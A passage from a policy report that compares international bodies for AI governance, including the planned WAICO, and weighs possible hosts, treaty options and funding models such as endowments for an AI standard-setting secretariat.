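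The signed agreement to establish WAICO enters into force after three ratifications, according to Magliveras. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO still needed two more ratifications before it could exist under its own treaty.

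WAICO is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The agreement gives WAICO a secretariat and a council where members make the decisions. Its civilian tasks include training, joint research, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. This last task could make WAICO a standard-setter, and Magliveras thinks the organization could adopt binding rules without a further treaty.

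The council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could carry a decision. On paper, no single country, including China, could block a decision.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. That scale has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO's council can also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. In addition, WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes, but an AI company could still help fund a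 body that works on AI standards.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members from the summer of 2026. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European standards organisations, counts 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD. SESEC says most have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt China-led standards.

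WAICO will probably depend more on one government than any of the other bodies except the Safety Report. China proposed it, hosts its headquarters and has by far the most advanced AI industry among its members. A member can leave with a year's notice once it has paid what it owes. If China left, the others would have to find a new headquarters and probably replace a large part of the budget. China is unlikely to leave a body it has just founded, but other members may hesitate to outvote a country they depend on for money and technology. WAICO has not started work, so there is no record to judge this by.

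### Membership and suppliers

Of these bodies, only the UN includes both the United States and China. The United States also belongs to GPAI and the network of institutes, and China to WAICO. A few countries have joined WAICO as well as GPAI or the network. Kenya is in WAICO and the network, and Serbia, which was due to co-chair GPAI's plenary in 2025, also signed the WAICO agreement.

The table gives the main supplier of each service. Two entries are inferences: that the British government pays most of the Safety Report's costs, and that China will provide WAICO's offices.

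| Body | Legal cover | Staff | Offices | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | OECD | OECD | OECD | OECD |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | UN | UN | UN | UN |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government | UK institute and Mila | UK institute and Mila | UK government |
| Network of AI institutes | None of its own | Members | Members | Members |
| WAICO (planned) | Its own treaty | Its own secretariat | China | Members |

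## Comparing possible hosts for an AI standard-setter

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed new international bodies to set rules for AI, and several of the designs borrow from the FSB or the FATF. Most proposals describe the body's tasks in some detail but give much less attention to who would employ its staff and fund it.

### Designs borrowed from finance

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, proposed the body most like the FSB. Their Geotechnology Stability Board would try to prevent AI crises and respond to those that happened. National regulators would support it, and it would deal directly with the largest AI companies. They named no host and wrote only that the board would "pool expertise and resources" when it came to funding.

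They also wanted the board to be able to take down an extremely dangerous open-source model or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB's decisions are not binding, so a board with the same legal form could only request a takedown. Bremmer's political argument for the comparison is stronger. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* points out that the United States, China and Europe still work together in the BIS, the IMF and the FSB despite their conflicts, because global finance is too important to let it break down.

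*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled on the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them, much as FATF assessors judge countries against 11 outcomes. Other countries could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

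They considered three legal forms for the organisation: a UN agency, an independent non-profit, and a public-private partnership like Gavi. Their outline of the whole system lists it as a non-profit. They suggested that "a group of aligned states" could invest in its creation.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, surveyed four kinds of institution: a scientific commission, a standard-setter, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. They named the FATF as a precedent for the standard-setter, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But they left open whether these institutions should be new or grow out of existing ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists financial standard-setters among the models other scholars use, along with the IAEA, the UN's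 climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN.

The proposals of 2026 are clearer about who would be in charge. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, is funded by the industry and answers to a government regulator. The body would test the most advanced models before release and could slow the whole industry down in an emergency. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog* explains that it would be accountable to the US government. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. OpenAI had backed a different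 version in May, also US-led but with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

Other proposals would place the authority elsewhere. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) would have the European Union lead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), whose contributors were mostly Chinese experts and companies, favours a system centred on the UN. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who co-led that paper, had also worked on the certification proposal, which took no firm position on the UN.

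Only one of these works examines the choice of host at any length, and it concerns the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of secretariat: a small team that changes with each summit, a core team that stays on, and a permanent office within an international organisation. They thought the permanent office would provide the most continuity, but warned that its host could influence it and that countries outside the host organisation might not trust it, as with China, for example, which does not belong to the OECD. They recommended the core team, which could grow later.

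### A treaty now or later

Some proposals start with a treaty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI affects national security and that one country's AI policies can harm others, so the regulator should be an organisation with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs and Clare (2024) propose a framework convention, a treaty that usually sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also recommends a treaty.

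The case for a treaty is strongest when the body needs power over companies or governments that do not want to cooperate. A committee of regulators cannot give itself the right to enter a data centre in another country or to order a company to stop training a model. If it tried, the company would challenge it in court and probably win.

A body that only sets standards and assesses countries does not need such powers. Trager and colleagues point out that their certification scheme would work without a treaty, because countries would comply to keep their access to foreign markets. They also cite research which found that international agreements were much more likely to have their intended effects if they had a trade component. The FATF's experience supports their argument, since governments change their laws to avoid its lists.

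A hosted body could also start sooner than one created by treaty. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) predicts that an AI crisis could create a "narrow opening" for cooperation, as the financial crisis did for the FSB and Basel III. G20 leaders were able to set up the FSB during that crisis because it took over an existing forum. Governments would struggle to negotiate and ratify a treaty that quickly.

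Treaties can be signed quickly. WAICO had 29 signatories within about a year, but those states had little to settle among themselves, and the United States was not one of them. A treaty between the United States and China would be much harder to agree. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

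The weak point in this plan is its promise of a later treaty. The Basel Committee, the FATF and the FSB have existed for 17 to 51 years, and none has moved to a treaty. Once a hosted body works well enough, its members have little reason to reopen its legal basis. Velasco and colleagues also expect that adding a formal structure to an existing process may require more complex negotiations than starting with one.

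The two sides disagree more about the body's final form than about its first few years. Even *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes an organisation that would begin as a place for debate and take on more regulation as support grew. The work could be staged in the same way. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI systems reach dangerous levels of ability. A hosted body could set standards and call meetings from the start, but verification would have to wait for a treaty or for each country to agree to inspections.

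Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that a new institution is the right answer. He would first build expertise in many places and connect it, as several separate organisations do for the internet. This would avoid giving one host too much influence, but the organisations in the network could still need hosts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, one of his examples, is hosted by the Internet Society. Meanwhile, pressure for a single body is growing. In October 2026, around 400 researchers called for an international body that could enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a framework with independent oversight, as reported in The Brussels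 Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Six criteria for a host

The four tests of independence used earlier for the financial bodies concern the rules between a host and its guest. Before writing any rules, the founders of an AI body would have to choose the host, and six criteria can help them:

1. Governments recognise the host's immunities, so that a court or ministry in one country cannot seize its files or stop its work.
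2. No single government can cut off the income.
3. The United States and China both belong to the host, since most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries.
4. The host can hire people who understand advanced AI systems, and can keep companies' and governments' secrets.
5. The host has no AI industry or programme of its own that the standards could help or harm.
6. The hosted body can leave without losing its staff, records and money.

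The table applies them to six possible hosts. "Possible" means that the founders could meet the criterion if they designed the institution well.

| | OECD | BIS | UN Secretariat or ITU | IAEA | National AI institute | New endowed foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Secure income | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| US and China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
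| Staff and secrets | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Possible |
| No competing stake | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No | Possible |
| Workable exit | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | Partly | Yes |

The BIS does best of the existing institutions. Argentina's creditors could not overcome its immunities, no parliament votes on its income, and its owners include the central banks of both the United States and China. The BIS says it has also secured legal status for offices in Hong Kong, Mexico City, Singapore, London, Toronto and several other cities.

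But the BIS exists to help central banks cooperate, and AI safety is mostly not their job. It could easily host a group on AI in finance, a subject the FSB already covers. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey warned G20 ministers that advanced AI models could make cyberattacks more dangerous, and asked authorities to support the safe release of such models (FSB (2026)). It would be harder to persuade central banks to pay for standards on, say, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An AI standard-setter would also be politically awkward from the start, and the BIS left mBridge soon after Putin's proposal had made that project awkward.

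The OECD has more relevant experience, since it has worked on AI policy for years. The FATF also shows that a body hosted by the OECD can include China, even though the OECD itself does not. But Chinese officials would have to trust a secretariat whose staff owe loyalty to an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Ho and colleagues warn that a club of aligned countries can make decisions more easily at first but may then struggle to attract other countries. The FATF did attract others, including China, but relations between the great powers were better then.

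The OECD also has its own AI work to protect. GPAI was absorbed into that work, and a standard-setter would need an agreement that prevented the same thing from happening to it.

The UN has the widest membership, so its decisions would have more legitimacy than those of any other host. But the United States, its largest funder, opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. UN employment rules are another obstacle. The Global Fund left WHO partly because these rules made it hard to introduce performance pay, and AI engineers cost much more to hire than grant managers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has long experience of technical standards, but it would have a conflict of interest because it promotes the use of AI through its annual AI for Good summit.

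The IAEA is more useful as a model for an AI standard-setter than as a host. It checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it is used to handling sensitive information. Its statute reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, which would give the United States and China seats as long as they stayed ahead. They also report that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover each other's technological secrets. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council accept such risks partly because they all want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They have no such shared interest in AI, where some of them are rivals. The IAEA's members would also have to extend its mandate well beyond atomic energy to host an AI body.

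A national AI institute could start fastest, because it already employs people who test advanced models. Britain's institute, for example, supports the International AI Safety Report. But a single government funds each national institute, can change its priorities, and usually wants its own AI industry to succeed. China would be unlikely to accept standards from an office inside the British or American government, and Britain and America would be unlikely to accept them from an office inside the Chinese government.

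National institutes could still do much of the work for a body hosted elsewhere. Under the certification scheme, national regulators deal with the companies, and the international staff mainly assess the regulators. The secretariat would therefore receive fewer company secrets, such as training algorithms and settings, so the host would need less elaborate security. This advantage would shrink if small countries asked the secretariat to monitor companies for them, a service that Trager and colleagues also propose.

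A new foundation would have none of the history that makes the other hosts awkward, but it would have to start from scratch. It could be set up in Switzerland, which has recognised another foundation, Gavi, and granted it immunities. The foundation could sign the contracts and manage the money, while a separate plenary of national regulators adopted the standards. The foundation's directors and donors would not need a vote in the plenary.

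### Why AI has no counterpart to the BIS

AI regulators would find it hard to create their own equivalent of the BIS. Central banks, many of which also supervise banks, both own the BIS and are its customers, and their business earns it enough to pay for committees that bring in no money.

AI regulators have no reserves to deposit. Most are small offices within ministries, funded by annual budgets, so they could not contribute much capital to a shared institution either. At the BIS's margin of about 0.24%, an institution would need about CHF 10 billion in deposits to earn CHF 24 million a year, before paying its bankers.

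It could try to sell something else. Regulators might pay for shared testing or access to computers, but their money would come from national budgets, which the FSB can avoid relying on because of the BIS's income. Companies could pay for certificates, but the standard-setter might lose customers if it made certificates hard to get.

The BIS also had many decades to build up the capital that makes it secure. A new body could get the same security only if someone gave it the capital at the start.

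### What a secretariat of 60 would cost

If the new body needs 60 staff, its secretariat would be larger than the FSB's and smaller than the FATF's. The FSB spent CHF 15.2 million on an average of 38 people, or about CHF 400,000 per person, according to its *Annual Financial Report* (2026). The FATF had 68 staff and a budget of €14.3 million in 2024, or about €211,000 per person.

| | FSB rate (CHF) | FATF rate (€) |
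|---|---:|---:|
| Staff costs per head | 363,000 | 154,000 |
| Other costs per head | 37,000 | 57,000 |
| Total per head | 400,000 | 211,000 |
| **60 people** | **24.0 million** | **12.6 million** |

A euro is worth slightly less than a Swiss franc, so the FATF's rate is about half the FSB's. Staff costs account for the whole difference, since the FATF's other costs, including rent and computers, are higher than the FSB's.

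Higher Swiss salaries raise the FSB's average cost per head, and American taxes add about CHF 24,000 to it. The two secretariats' averages also cover different kinds of staff. Only 51 of the FATF's 68 staff work on policy, and support staff usually earn less, while many of the people who run the FSB's payroll and computers work for the BIS and are not included in the FSB's average.

Governments had lent the FATF eight of its 68 staff. If they paid those eight people's full salaries, the FATF's budget covered the pay of only the other 60, and the full cost of a 68-person secretariat would be €14.3 million. An AI body could also save money by borrowing staff, but it would then depend on the governments that lent them.

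Neither figure includes the computing and engineers' pay that make AI work expensive. Banking supervisors can write a capital rule with a spreadsheet, but checking a safety test for an advanced model requires running the model, often many thousands of times. The secretariat would also compete for engineers with companies that pay far more than central banks do. The next table adds rough amounts for these items to the FSB's rate. It assumes 20 of the 60 staff are engineers who cost twice the FSB's average, and the body rents 500 AI chips all year at CHF 3 an hour each. For offices and services, it uses the earlier crude estimate of CHF 97,000 a head for what the BIS provides free.

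| CHF million | Each year | Endowment needed at 3% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60 staff at the FSB's rate | 24.0 | 800 |
| Offices and services | 5.8 | 193 |
| Higher pay for 20 engineers | 7.3 | 243 |
| 500 rented AI chips | 13.1 | 437 |
| **Total** | **50.2** | **1,673** |

The total is more than twice the first figure, and the computing cost is the least certain part. A body that left all testing to national institutes could do without the chips and employ fewer engineers. One that wanted to repeat the tests of several leading companies might need many more chips. The founders should decide who will run the tests before they set a budget.

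### An endowment

An endowment is money that an institution invests and tries to preserve, spending only part of the return. If the investments earn 5% a year and costs rise by 2%, the institution can spend about 3% of the fund each year and the fund will keep pace with costs. At that rate, spending CHF 24 million a year requires an endowment of CHF 800 million. With the FATF's lower costs, the endowment would need to be €420 million.

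No government could stop this income, but a fall in the markets could reduce it. If a fund of CHF 800 million lost a quarter of its value, 3% of the remaining CHF 600 million would be CHF 18 million a year, enough for 45 staff instead of 60. The foundation could limit the cuts by basing each year's spending on the fund's average value over several years, or by keeping two years' costs, about CHF 48 million, in cash.

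Governments are the most natural donors. Twenty of them could raise CHF 800 million by giving CHF 40 million each. But an annual fee of CHF 1.2 million each would fund the same secretariat, so contributing to an endowment would mean paying 33 years of fees at once. Governments would also give up the option of withholding money later, which would help the body stay independent but might lead a finance ministry to refuse.

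A smaller endowment could be a reasonable compromise. About CHF 267 million would pay for 20 people at the FSB's rate, and members' fees could pay for the other 40. If a large member then stopped paying, the secretariat would have to cut its work, but unlike the FSB, it would have an endowment to pay for holding meetings, keeping its records and looking for new money.

Charitable foundations and wealthy individuals could decide faster than governments. But they answer to fewer people, and a standard-setter that regulators from 40 countries are supposed to trust should not owe its existence to one or two donors. A donor whose fortune consists of technology shares would also have much the same conflict of interest as an AI company.

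### Money from AI companies

The largest AI companies could raise the money more easily than most foundations. Five of them could fund the endowment with CHF 160 million each. There is also a case for making them pay, rather than taxpayers in countries such as Kenya or Portugal, because the companies' products create the risks that the standards would address.

An irrevocable endowment would protect the body from companies' influence better than annual donations, because a company that pays every year can threaten to stop. Donors would still have the most influence at the start, when the founders write the statutes and choose the first directors. A company could make its gift conditional on a narrow mandate or a chair it likes. It could also hint at a second gift once computing costs had outgrown the first.

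Gifts of shares in AI companies would be worse than gifts of cash. If the endowment held such shares, a strict standard that hurt a company's profits would also reduce the secretariat's budget. The foundation should sell the shares immediately and invest the money broadly, although a fund that tracks the world's stock markets would still hold shares in some AI companies.

A compulsory levy is the main alternative. Brokers must pay FINRA's fees even if they dislike its rules. For AI, every country with a large developer would have to pass a law to collect the levy, and American companies would probably pay most of it. The US government could then cut off much of the income by changing one law, so the levy would fail the test that no single government should control the money. This matters less for the body Hassabis proposed, which would answer to the US government anyway, but it would matter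 a great deal to China.

Founders who accepted company money could limit donors' influence by capping each company's share of the endowment, banning gifts for particular projects, publishing every contribution and keeping donors off the board. If companies needed a formal voice, the founders could copy the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. According to Trager and colleagues, its general assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so business interests cannot outvote the other two groups by joining in large numbers.

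These rules would not give the secretariat access to the companies' models. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them, and even a standard-setter with its own money would have the same problem. A company that gave the secretariat no money could still delay access to an unreleased model, offer a weakened version or limit the number of tests, and only a law in its home country could force it to cooperate.
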